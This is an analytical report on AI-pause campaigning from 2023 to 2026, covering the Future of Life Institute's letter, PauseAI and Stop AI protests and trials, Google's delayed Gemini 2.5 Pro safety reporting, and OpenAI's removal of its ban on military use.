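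The companies' actions are better evidence, and they weakly support the first table. In July 2023 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic set up the Frontier Model Forum to share safety research and good practice. They could have used it to discuss a joint pause, or at least a way to check each other's training runs, but they announced neither. Competition law may have been one reason, since regulators can act against companies that agree to hold back products.

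Google also kept training Gemini after Altman said publicly that GPT-5 was not in training, and The Decoder still expected Google to have Gemini, its most powerful system to date, later that year. This is only weak evidence that Google was not mainly worried about OpenAI racing ahead. Altman's statement should have made a pause more attractive to a company with that worry, but he had made no promise, Google could not verify what he said, and Google was trying to catch up with GPT-4, which OpenAI already had.

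Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, thought good intentions were not enough. He used Anthropic as his example in Analytics India Magazine's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure*. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't taking safety seriously enough, but two years later, he said, they were doing the same thing as OpenAI. He concluded that somebody outside the companies would have to tell all of them to stop.

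In 2023 the Future of Life Institute hoped that a public commitment by all the labs would free them to pause, which it believed they already wanted to do. By the letter's first anniversary, it judged them more harshly. Aguirre wrote in March 2024 that the companies had, if anything, sped up, and had shown that "their primary commitment is to speed and their own competitive advantage". If Aguirre was right, the labs had never wanted a pause enough to agree to one voluntarily, and only a penalty would have made them stop.

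### Did the letter change anything outside the companies?

Some signatories, including Tegmark, had not expected a halt and mainly wanted people to feel able to voice their fears about AI. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, told Analytics India Magazine that a six-month pause was neither realistic nor sufficient, and that the signatories had proposed it to start a discussion. Judging the letter by that aim means looking at its effects on politics and public opinion.

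In its six-month review, the Future of Life Institute claimed that the letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". As signs of its influence, the institute listed congressional hearings, White House meetings, a stronger draft of the EU's AI law and opinion polls showing public concern, but it also quoted Marcus as saying, "No new laws have passed." Aguirre's anniversary review added to the list an executive order by President Biden, the first global AI Safety Summit in Britain and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* judged that the organisers had failed to get a pause but might be succeeding in a longer effort to slow AI down.

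All of these things happened after the letter, but ChatGPT came earlier and could have caused both the letter and the political reaction. Opening the May hearing, Hawley said that it could not have taken place a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". Marcus told the senators that he had turned to policy work in mid-February, more than a month before the letter, after Microsoft left its erratic Bing chatbot on the market. The letter still deserves some credit for one exchange at the hearing, in which Hawley used it to ask Altman directly whether he would pause, and Altman had to answer under oath.

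In September 2023 Tegmark cited a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. A single poll can't show whether the letter changed anyone's mind, but the Pew Research Center had asked Americans the same question several times. The share who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. During those eight months, ChatGPT also spread, OpenAI released GPT-4, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to warn about AI. The letter may account for some of the rise, but nobody can say how much.

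On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. It contained no request for them to act, which explains why they signed it but not the March letter.

The one-sentence statement is the kind of result one would expect if the March letter had made it acceptable to talk about extinction. David Krueger, then at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence because more people would agree to it than to a long letter, and the arguments over the March letter may have strengthened his case. But two months after the letter, the statement's organisers wrote that people still found it difficult to speak up about the most extreme risks. Hinton also signed the statement,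 although he had rejected the pause on the grounds that the research would simply happen in China, so he evidently did not need to agree with the letter to speak out.

**The British summit.** On 29 March, the day newspapers reported the letter, the British government published a plan for AI that emphasised innovation and proposed no new regulator. Ten weeks later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a global summit on AI safety. The available evidence points to influences other than the letter for this quick change in priorities. Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, and when the one-sentence statement came out, he shared it and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". The March letter may have contributed indirectly, by making that statement possible. Aguirre told Axios that the British process was now the best hope of slowing AI down. The 28 countries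 that signed the summit's declaration in November promised to cooperate on safety but did not promise a pause.

The letter may have influenced the contents of the EU AI Act, though it didn't prompt the Act itself, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. On 17 April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the Act published a reply to the letter. They found parts of it alarmist but agreed with its core message that powerful AI needed political attention. They promised to write rules for such systems into the Act and called for a summit of world leaders. This reply is the best evidence that the letter had an indirect effect, because people drafting the law said they were responding to it.

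It is hard to say how much the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter influenced the EU's AI Act. EU governments had already added rules for general-purpose AI to their version of the Act in December 2022. The final law puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This resembles the institute's advice to regulate by computation, but others had recommended that too. A developer above the threshold must test its model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but it does not have to stop training.

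## 2023 to 2025: the first street protests, blockades and hunger strikes

Joep Meindertsma, who ran a Dutch software company, thought the danger of AI called for more than signing the March 2023 letter. He had worried about AI since reading *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and he believed that humanity might be close to extinction. He put his job on hold and, in May 2023, founded PauseAI in Utrecht. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), the group took its name from the letter, and the Future of Life Institute later became its largest single funder.

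### PauseAI's demands and first protests

PauseAI wants developers to stop training the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely. It asks governments to set up an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Developers could then train a general AI system only if they could guarantee its safety, and release it only if it had no dangerous capabilities.

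No single company could grant most of these demands, such as setting up the agency, but PauseAI still held many of its protests outside company offices.

The first, in May 2023, drew about five people to Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. In November the group protested outside the British AI summit at Bletchley Park. Meindertsma called the summit's declaration a small first step and said the world needed binding treaties. In February 2024 dozens of people from PauseAI and an allied group, No AGI, gathered at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office* reported that they wanted OpenAI to stop working on advanced AI and end its relationship with the military, but OpenAI did neither.

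*Why Protesters Are Demanding Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024) reported that supporters held protests in thirteen countries on 13 May 2024, shortly before the next summit, in Seoul. Some protesters in San Francisco held signs urging OpenAI's staff to quit. Those staff had leverage, but a stranger on the street would find it harder than a colleague to persuade an engineer to resign.

PauseAI was small. At one point it counted more than 1,000 members and over 15 protests in seven countries, though these figures probably predate the thirteen-country protest. It has been a registered Dutch charity since February 2024. Until the spring of 2025, no PauseAI protest in Britain had drawn 50 people, and Joseph Miller ran the British branch largely alone. The branch now costs about £100,000 a year to run, less than half of what an inexperienced AI specialist could earn in 2018.

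Anyone who joins a PauseAI protest must accept a code of conduct that requires nonviolence, compliance with the law and "action over doom", which means talking about solutions. The code makes it easier for politicians to meet the group and for cautious people to join it. It also prevents PauseAI from stopping anyone from getting to work, so a company can wait for a protest to end with almost no disruption.

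### The split over breaking the law

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI and wanted to go further, using civil disobedience, which means breaking the law openly and without violence to press a demand. Reichstadter had already used it in June 2022, when he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling (Morgan, 2026, *Inside the AI resistance*). He had also gone on a two-week hunger strike over climate change in Miami that spring. Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organisation PauseAI US, would not accept lawbreaking. "I kicked them out," she told Goldman.

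The two men founded Stop AI in 2024. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* traces the group to "No AGI", a social media hashtag. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental tasks. Stop AI wants a permanent international ban on developing AGI and wants the government to shut OpenAI down. The group consisted mostly of a few people who had once shared a house in West Oakland, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*.

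Kirchner argued for a permanent ban on the grounds that nobody can prove that something smarter than people will stay safe forever. If he is right, PauseAI's demand might have much the same effect, since a pause that lasts until developers can guarantee safety would never end. The groups differed more over tactics than over what would happen to OpenAI if they won.

In October 2024 Stop AI announced a sit-in at OpenAI's entrance and said a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading AI companies' offices and data centres. An organiser who posted the announcement in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* thought a small group could be a "thorn in OpenAI's side" and draw public attention, but that stopping AI would take many communities acting together.

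### The blockades and the trial

Stop AI blocked the road in front of one OpenAI office in San Francisco on 12 September 2024, and the entrance to another on 24 September and 21 October. Kirchner and Reichstadter were due to stand trial in January 2025 but expected a delay. Meanwhile the group kept protesting, and some of its protests were legal. It recorded 18 sign-ups for a demonstration on 10 January where people planned only to hold signs.

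The action that led to a verdict took place on 22 February 2025, when protesters locked a steel chain through the handles of OpenAI's front doors and sat down in front. OpenAI called the police. Officers told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors*. Some refused, and police arrested three people, as FOX 11 Los Angeles' *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reported. Police then cut the chain. It was a Saturday and the offices were closed, so the blockade can hardly have delayed any work.

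The defendants admitted blocking the doors. They planned to use the trial to argue the dangers of AI before a jury, relying on the necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. Courts usually expect the harm to be imminent and the defendant to have had no reasonable lawful alternative. The first was difficult to show because the harm was a prediction, and the second because the police had offered the protesters a spot on the pavement. Wynd Kaufmyn, a defendant who had taught computer science at a local college for more than 40 years, told reporters that the group believed there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years.

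In November 2025 an investigator for the defence walked on stage at a San Francisco theatre and served Sam Altman with a subpoena. The stunt made national news and was probably the blockaders' greatest success with the press. Reichstadter credited the blockades with bringing it about. But Altman's lawyers fought the subpoena, and it was no longer in force by the end of December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. When Kaufmyn's trial opened in 2026, Gazetteer SF was the only outlet to attend the group's press conference in response to its emailed invitation.

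Stuart Russell, who had signed the March 2023 letter, testified as an expert for the defence, but in June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. The judge dismissed the first charge because of concerns about free speech and sentenced her to 14 days in jail. She expected to serve seven. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reported that she also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and could work off her fines with 128 hours of community service. Democracy Now! described her as the first person believed to have gone to jail for protesting against AI development.

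Kaufmyn was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. Reichstadter went to jail in December 2025 for allegedly returning to OpenAI's offices against a judge's order, and was still awaiting trial in February 2026. Kirchner never came to court. He had broken with Stop AI in November 2025 after allegedly assaulting its new leader, and OpenAI locked down its offices because of threats he had reportedly made.

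OpenAI made no concession to Stop AI and did not answer KQED's questions about it. Stop AI's members elected Matthew Hall as leader in the autumn of 2025, and he moved the group away from talking only about extinction because he thought people who were frightened "just kind of shut down". Its last public event that year was a vigil at City Hall. After her conviction, Kaufmyn said the group was turning towards the city's legislators because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". PauseAI had started in 2023 with much the same view.

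### Google's promise and Gemini 2.5 Pro

PauseAI's protest in London on 30 June 2025 was unusual because the group asked a company to keep a promise it had already made. Google and other developers had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* relies on two of these commitments. Under Commitment I, developers assess a model's risks before deploying it and consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". Under Commitment VIII, they explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks.

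The commitments were voluntary, and those qualifying phrases gave companies a lot of discretion. Commitment VIII did require a developer to announce something, but the developer could satisfy it by announcing that no government had tested its model.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it beat rival systems on standard tests by "meaningful margins". Developers usually report safety testing in a model card, a document that describes how they built and tested a model. Google published one three weeks late and added to it in stages.

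| Date in 2025 | What Google did |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Released the model, labelled "experimental", without a safety report |
| 3 April | Told the news site TechCrunch that it had run safety tests and would publish a model card at the full launch |
| 9 April | Did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model |
| 16 April | Published a short model card with a brief section on safety and no mention of outside testers |
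| 28 April | Added 17 pages on specific tests and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them |
| Late June | Published a longer technical report |

Google defended the delay by saying that it used experimental releases to collect feedback from a limited group before the real launch. But TIME pointed out that within days Google had offered the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people. It is hard to see how a release that wide would not count as "deployment".

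PauseAI's charge under Commitment I was weaker than its charge under Commitment VIII. Google said it had tested the model before release, and a commitment to assess risks does not require publishing the assessment the same day. PauseAI alleged only that Google had violated the "spirit" of Commitment I. The group had a good case on Commitment VIII, because Google still had not said whether any government had been involved when the protest took place three months after release, even though journalists had asked directly.

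PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) sets out the demonstrators' three demands. They wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models. They also wanted it to name the government agencies and other outsiders who tested each released model, and to say when they did so. PauseAI's ultimate goal was still a moratorium, but it did not ask Google for one at the protest.

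PauseAI had advertised more than 100 participants. About 60 came, which still made it the group's biggest protest up to then.

On 29 August PauseAI's British branch published an open letter to Demis Hassabis with the same three demands. Its volunteers had emailed their representatives to ask for signatures, and PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63 signatories from more than ten parties. Newspapers accurately called them British lawmakers, but the term could mislead, because only 14 sat in the House of Commons. Another 22 sat in the House of Lords, and 27 in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which don't regulate AI developers. The best known was probably Des Browne, a former defence secretary.

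The signatories could not force Google to act, because Britain had no law requiring safety reports. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had promised before the 2024 election to "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. But by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for regulation to stay closer to the Trump administration. The politicians' standing did help turn a demand from 60 demonstrators into a story in TIME, and Google had to respond to it.

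Google's spokesperson said the company was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that the company also stood by its testing and reporting. It accepted none of the three demands.

But Google did give TIME some of the information it had withheld since April. The outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google had also shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, but only after releasing it to the public. That was more damaging than the secrecy about government testing that the letter's signatories had complained of, because an institute that gets a model after its release can still find dangers but can't warn anyone in time to prevent the release.

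**Did anything change?** The protest cannot have caused the model card or its April update, because Google published both two months earlier. If anyone outside Google deserves credit, journalists deserve more of it. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) raised the broken promises on 9 April, and the card appeared a week later. That may be a coincidence, since Google had already said it would publish one. The longer report came out within days of the protest, but Google had promised it in May.

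Google's disclosure of the testers' names in August is more likely to have been a direct effect. The company had refused to name them to reporters in the spring, but did so when TIME asked about a letter that 60 politicians had signed. It named testers for only one model, and five months late, but this met part of the third demand.

Google then gave the UK AI Security Institute access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before releasing it in November 2025. PauseAI's British branch has suggested that its letter helped cause this. The timing fits, and Google would have been embarrassed to admit to a second late handover. But the institute had its own reasons to press for early access and was in regular contact with the developers. I think the letter was probably at most one of several influences, and nobody outside Google can say whether the company would have done the same without it.

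Google was also far from the worst offender. OpenAI had released a research tool in February 2025 and published its safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's model card. It published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. Musk's xAI had released Grok 4 in July without any report. Joseph Miller told TIME that PauseAI had singled out Google because DeepMind was nearby, in London. This made sense for a small group with almost no travel budget, but it meant Google could easily point to rivals that had done worse and faced no protest. Miller concluded that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for regulation.

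### The hunger strikes of September 2025

Reichstadter left Stop AI in August 2025 during internal disputes, although the group later said it had removed him. At the start of September, he began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He wanted Dario Amodei, the chief executive, to meet him, acknowledge that AI could destroy humanity and call for an end to AI development. He also asked Anthropic's directors and employees to stop their work.

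Days later Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, followed his example outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered the strikes. Neither company responded, according to Morgan.

Reichstadter ended his hunger strike after 30 days on only vitamins and electrolytes, saying his "body was beginning to shut down". Amodei had not met him.

Nearly all the direct harm of a hunger strike falls on the striker. It can only move a company whose managers would be ashamed to let the striker suffer, or whose staff, customers or regulators would hold the suffering against it. Anthropic looked like a reasonable target, since Amodei had signed the 2023 statement on extinction and did not need to be convinced of the danger. But he could accept the danger and still think the world was better off with Anthropic at the front of the race. Just agreeing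 to meet Reichstadter might also have encouraged others to starve themselves outside his office.

The demands were also poorly suited to a hunger strike. A meeting would have taken an hour of Amodei's time, but calling for an end to AI development would have contradicted his company's purpose. Reichstadter had not publicly offered to accept anything in between.

### What a small protest costs a company

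The damage from a blockade is easy to estimate roughly. Suppose it keeps 1,000 employees out of the office for three hours, that an hour of each employee's time is worth $200, and that a fifth of the work can't be done from home:

1,000 × 3 × $200 × 0.2 = $120,000

These invented numbers overstate what the protesters achieved on a Saturday, when the office was closed. Based on its S-1, Anthropic's revenue was roughly $6.4 million a day in the first half of 2025 and $90 million a day a year later. At those rates, $120,000 equals about half an hour of revenue in 2025 and two minutes in 2026. A blockade on each of 250 working days would cost $30 million, which a large developer could afford without changing its plans. Long before that, the police would have cleared the doors and judges would have ordered the protesters to stay away, as they did with Reichstadter and Kaufmyn.

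An office blockade doesn't interrupt sales either, because the models run in data centres elsewhere. Stop AI mentioned barricading data centres in its 2024 announcement, and a successful blockade there might matter more. But the computers would keep running during a blockade, so the protesters would have had to keep maintenance staff out for a long time, at sites far from their homes.

Protests could also drive away a company's customers by damaging its reputation. PauseAI addressed its Gemini demands to Google and gave the public no particular way to act on them. A late model card was unlikely to make someone who used Gemini to rewrite emails switch to another product, and most alternatives had similar faults.

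There is no public evidence that any of the 2023–2025 protests made hiring noticeably harder for AI companies. Good researchers are scarce, so a small group might do a company the most harm by deterring recruits, and a candidate who walks past a man on hunger strike may well hesitate to join. But if the protest persuades her that Anthropic is dangerous, it has probably persuaded her that OpenAI and Google are too. She would then have to give up frontier AI altogether, which is much harder than choosing another employer.

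Luders's comparison between the harm a protest threatens and the burden of meeting its demands helps to explain why the Gemini campaign got further than the others. None of these protests threatened the companies with much, but their demands were very different. Stop AI asked OpenAI to close, while PauseAI asked Google to name some testers, which a spokesperson did in one email. Google avoided the harder demand for a timetable, which could have forced it to hold back a finished model while staff completed the safety report.

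### Copying the climate movement

Some people who take the risks of AI seriously think the protests do more harm than good. One critic accused PauseAI of a "cargo cult" approach, meaning it copied the form of climate activism without understanding why that activism worked. The critic argued that because AI protesters can't point to a scientific consensus, as climate protesters can, people who see them blockading an office over human extinction will take them for cranks. The critic also feared that PauseAI would ally with artists, environmentalists and other opponents of AI, and end up campaigning against image generators that had nothing to do with extinction.

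The part about blockades is unfair to PauseAI, which forbids them and expelled the people who wanted them. It fits Stop AI much better, whose members have taken advice from Extinction Rebellion, the British climate group known for blocking roads.

The point about consensus is a good one, though expert opinion is less one-sided than it implies. PauseAI's briefing for parliamentarians, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,000 AI researchers in which half put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more. This shows that the fear is respectable, but not that experts agree on a pause, and many who share the fear oppose one. Climate activists can also point to floods and heatwaves that have already happened, while people who warn about superintelligence have to ask passers-by to trust a forecast.

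The Gemini protest largely avoided this problem. People could agree that Google should keep its word without believing that AI might cause human extinction, and Browne and Baroness Kidron, a digital rights campaigner, could support the letter on grounds of transparency alone.

Another critic complained that PauseAI's "juvenile stunts" made everyone who worked on AI safety look less serious, and said that protesters had called Altman and Amodei evil. When others asked for evidence, the critic conceded that protesters in the video had chanted that Hassabis and Amodei were "reckless", which is mild for a street protest. It is harder to judge whether such protests lower the standing of researchers and lobbyists with officials, because officials who stop returning calls rarely explain why.

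Meindertsma replied to his critics that protests were the most visible part of PauseAI's work but only a small part, and that most of its results had come from "invisible volunteer lobbying". He had spent far more time writing to and meeting politicians and journalists than standing outside offices, and had built a tool to help volunteers write to their representatives. He thought protests and lobbying supported each other, as they had at Greenpeace for decades, because protests brought in volunteers and made the group recognisable, and lobbying gave politicians the details.

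He had an obvious interest in saying so, and invisible results are hard to check. But the Gemini campaign supports his claim fairly well. A street protest by sixty people won no concession from Google, whereas a letter that volunteers had promoted by email got an answer and a few names. Several of the MPs who signed the letter later spoke in a parliamentary debate on AI safety that PauseAI's British branch had proposed and helped to organise in December 2025. Such debates oblige a minister to reply but cannot change the law.

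Lobbying results should be treated with the same scepticism as any others. In the summer of 2025, volunteers from PauseAI and other groups phoned voters or officials to oppose a federal ban on state AI laws. On 1 July, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, a rare win for campaigners. Given that margin, the senators would almost certainly have voted the same way without PauseAI's calls.

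## January 2024 to 2025: OpenAI drops its ban on military use

On 10 January 2024, OpenAI published a rewritten usage policy that no longer included its ban on "military and warfare". Protesters who gathered at its headquarters that February wanted it to end its relationship with the military, but by the summer of 2025 it had a Pentagon contract to develop AI for "warfighting".

### The old ban

The February version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) disallowed any "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and, separately, "high risk government decision-making". It listed weapons development and "military and warfare" as examples of the first. OpenAI might require customers who broke the rules to change their products, and customers with repeated or serious violations might lose their accounts.

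Intelligence officials were already interested in ChatGPT. In March 2023 Phillip Chudoba of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images for the military and spy agencies, told a conference that he expected such tools to predict things human analysts had not thought of. The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023) reported that OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce its ban against the agency. A spokesperson sent only a link to the policy. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said this showed "the weakness of leaving it to companies to police themselves".

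In June Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, began offering GPT-4 to American government agencies through its cloud service. The Defense Technical Information Center, which collects and shares military research, planned to experiment with the models, according to Data Center Knowledge. It is unclear whether OpenAI thought its ban covered customers who used its models through Microsoft.

The ban may not have kept many soldiers or spies from using OpenAI's models, but it gave outsiders a plain sentence to cite against the company. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University who studies military technology, told The Intercept that ethics guidelines create "hostages to fortune", meaning statements that may later cause trouble for whoever made them. OpenAI removed the ban eight months later.

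### The two texts compared

The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* quoted the old and new wording within days of the change. The main differences were these:

| Subject | Before 10 January 2024 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Military work | No "military and warfare" | No mention |
| Weapons | No weapons development | No developing or using weapons |
| Physical harm | No activity with a high risk of physical harm | No harming yourself or others, including injuring people or destroying property |
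| Government decisions | No "high risk government decision-making" | No such entry in the rules covering all services |
| Computer attacks | No generating malware | No unauthorised activity that violates a system's security |

OpenAI slightly widened the weapons rule to cover using weapons as well as developing them. It also removed the word "risk" from the rule on harm, which had forbidden activities that were likely enough to hurt someone and now forbade hurting people. Harm is harder to establish in advance than a risk of harm.

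The old text was ambiguous because OpenAI had listed "military and warfare" as an example of activity with a high risk of physical harm. The natural reading was that everything a military did counted as high-risk, but a lawyer could argue that OpenAI meant only military work that might hurt people.

The natural reading of OpenAI's old text forbade a military supply officer from using ChatGPT to process purchase orders, though the lawyer's reading allowed it. The new text permitted this, apparently even for missile orders, because it mentioned developing and using weapons but not buying them. OpenAI added weapons procurement to the list in October 2025. Some US military personnel seem to have used ChatGPT before the policy changed. The Intercept found custom versions which suggested that they were already using it to speed up paperwork.

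Chudoba imagined an analyst asking a model to find patterns in satellite data. The old policy's entries on the military and on high-risk government decisions restricted this use. After the rewrite, the analyst only had to obey the law and avoid using the model for weapons or to injure people. OpenAI told The Washington Times (2024) that it still banned "communications surveillance", so searching through intercepted phone calls was presumably banned too. But the same analysis of a road network can help plan an evacuation or an airstrike, and OpenAI might not be able to tell which one it was for.

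The hardest case is a model that ranks possible airstrike targets while an officer makes the final choice. The old policy banned this on any reading. Whether the new policy did depended on what it means to "use" a weapon. Choosing the target is arguably part of using the missile, but one could also say that the officer uses the missile and the model only sorts a list. When The Intercept asked whether the ban on harm covered all military use, OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix declined to say. He repeated that nobody, including the military, could use the technology to develop or use weapons or to injure people.

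OpenAI gave a clearer answer in July 2026, when its *Principles for National Security Partnerships* stated that uses related to targeting were "not categorically disallowed", though systems that perform critical targeting functions would need "heightened scrutiny". The document also required "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force, but not necessarily a human decision about each action a system takes.

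### How the deletion came out

OpenAI did not announce that it was dropping the ban. In the changelog of its *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI wrote only that it had updated the policy on 10 January 2024 "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". Even someone looking for changes could miss the ban's removal. In *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, Bai (2024) logged the rewrite for Open Terms Archive, which tracks companies' terms. Bai noted changes such as new rules on profanity in the names of custom chatbots, and wrote that the universal rules had "integrated the preexisting restrictions".

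The company's explanation changed over a few days. Felix first told The Intercept that OpenAI wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, because ordinary users could now build their own versions of ChatGPT. In a later email he added that some national security uses fitted OpenAI's mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was creating with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. OpenAI then told The Washington Times that the old policy had not made clear whether such work was allowed.

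This argument has some merit. The DARPA project was meant to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. Few people would call that warfare, although DARPA is part of the Pentagon. The old rule could also have barred research that was useful to OpenAI because it exposed weaknesses in its products. Alvaro Velasquez, a programme manager at DARPA, said in October 2023 that he had funded work that bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards and obtained instructions for making a bomb.

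But OpenAI could have dealt with both cases by adding an exception for defensive cybersecurity and safety testing. Instead, it removed the whole category, and the new text was less clear about targeting than the old one. Wanting a more readable page explains why OpenAI rewrote it, but not why it deleted this category.

Heidy Khlaaf, then engineering director at the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, reviewed the change for The Intercept. She had written a paper with OpenAI researchers in 2022 that flagged the risk of military use. She objected that the company now emphasised compliance with the law over safety, although much of what militaries do is lawful. She also said that language models were biased and made things up, so using them in war would probably increase civilian casualties. Her first point is slightly overstated, because OpenAI still banned weapons development even where it was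 legal. Her second point is weaker now that models are much more accurate, but a rare mistake in a list of targets can still kill people.

Myers West noted that OpenAI dropped the ban amid reports that AI systems were being used to target people in Gaza, though she cited nothing connecting the two. She also thought the new language was vague and left open how OpenAI would enforce it. She was right about enforcement, which the company had already refused to discuss when the rule was much simpler.

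Suchman's objection has held up best. She thought that replacing "military and warfare" with "weapons" left OpenAI room to support the systems around a weapon, such as command and control, while claiming to have nothing to do with the weapon itself. She called that distinction disingenuous because the weapon is part of the larger system.

All three were commenting at a reporter's request, and their comments hardly amounted to a campaign. They set OpenAI no deadline and made no threats. The press questions had one small direct effect, getting OpenAI to connect the rewrite publicly with national security work, but OpenAI did not restore the ban.

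### OpenAI's argument for national security work

OpenAI (2024) set out its reasons on 24 October, the day the White House published a memorandum on AI and national security. It argued that democracies should lead in developing AI, and that AI could help them protect people, deter adversaries and prevent wars. Most of its examples were peaceful, including the work with DARPA, cutting paperwork at the US Agency for International Development, and bioscience research with Los Alamos National Laboratory. It also suggested its models could help the government study and reduce civilian harm. It said its policy and national security teams would review each proposed use.

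The 2026 principles give a fuller argument, mainly about who should decide how governments use AI. OpenAI holds that accountable democratic institutions should decide, rather than "a small group of private actors". It argues that officials cannot govern a technology well without access to it, and that authoritarian states will use AI even if democracies do not. OpenAI also rejects a fixed line between offence and defence, because the same capability can serve either purpose.

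A blanket ban looks hard to defend against this, because it would keep a company from helping the Pentagon protect hospital records as well as from helping it bomb a hospital. Khlaaf also shares part of OpenAI's premise. In 2026, when she was chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, she told The Intercept that she was worried to see private companies making decisions in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations", including what safeguards should limit a state's use of AI.

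However, a company that declines to sell something to an elected government is not making the government's decisions for it, because the government can buy from somebody else. That was harder in 2023, when few developers could match GPT-4 and a refusal by OpenAI might have left the Pentagon with a clearly worse product. By July 2025 the Pentagon had contracts with four leading developers, so a refusal by one of them would have done little damage to national defence, but for the same reason it would have prevented very little.

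The appeal to democratic accountability also holds only if voters can find out what their government is buying. Poulson explains that the Pentagon favours "other transaction agreements" for its AI work, and that these are exempt from disclosure in the public database of federal spending. OpenAI's 2025 contract was one of them. The Pentagon announced the award, but The Intercept had to sue to see the terms.

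### From drone defence to "warfighting"

OpenAI moved into defence gradually. In October, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had partnered with Carahsoft, a contractor through which agencies can buy technology with little paperwork, to try to win work from the Defense Department. Little of this work was available yet, and in November Fortune (2024) described most of the military's generative AI work as small projects and tests.

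On 4 December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a company that makes drones and other military hardware. According to the press release, carried in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), the companies would combine OpenAI's models with Anduril's defence systems and its Lattice software to protect American and allied personnel from drone attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) reported that they would train the models on Anduril's data about drones to "detect, assess and respond to" threats in real time.

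This is hard to reconcile with the rules OpenAI had kept. A system that shoots down a drone destroys property, and most people would call it a weapon. OpenAI answered that the project was purely defensive, but its January rules banned developing weapons without distinguishing defensive ones from others. This is close to what Suchman had expected.

Some OpenAI employees objected the same day. The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* reported that they asked on internal forums how the company would keep the technology from being used against aircraft with people on board. The article drew on messages that the Washington Post had seen. One employee accused the company of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons maker, and another worried about its reputation. Others supported the deal. Executives quickly replied that the work was defensive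 and that authoritarian states would pursue military AI regardless. When executives argued for supplying elected governments, some employees pointed out that the United States also arms authoritarian allies.

Nothing in that account suggests that anyone resigned or refused to work on the project. The Intercept and The Washington Times mentioned no staff protest in their coverage of the January rewrite.

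By June 2025 OpenAI was more open about its plans. Katrina Mulligan, its head of federal partnerships, said she was working on four projects involving the national laboratories, the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the defence industry, according to The Washington Times (2025). Two weeks later the U.S. Department of Defense awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for "critical national security challenges in both warfighting and enterprise domains". "Enterprise" here means office work. OpenAI said in its own announcement that the project would help the department transform its administrative operations, and did not use the word "warfighting" to describe it.

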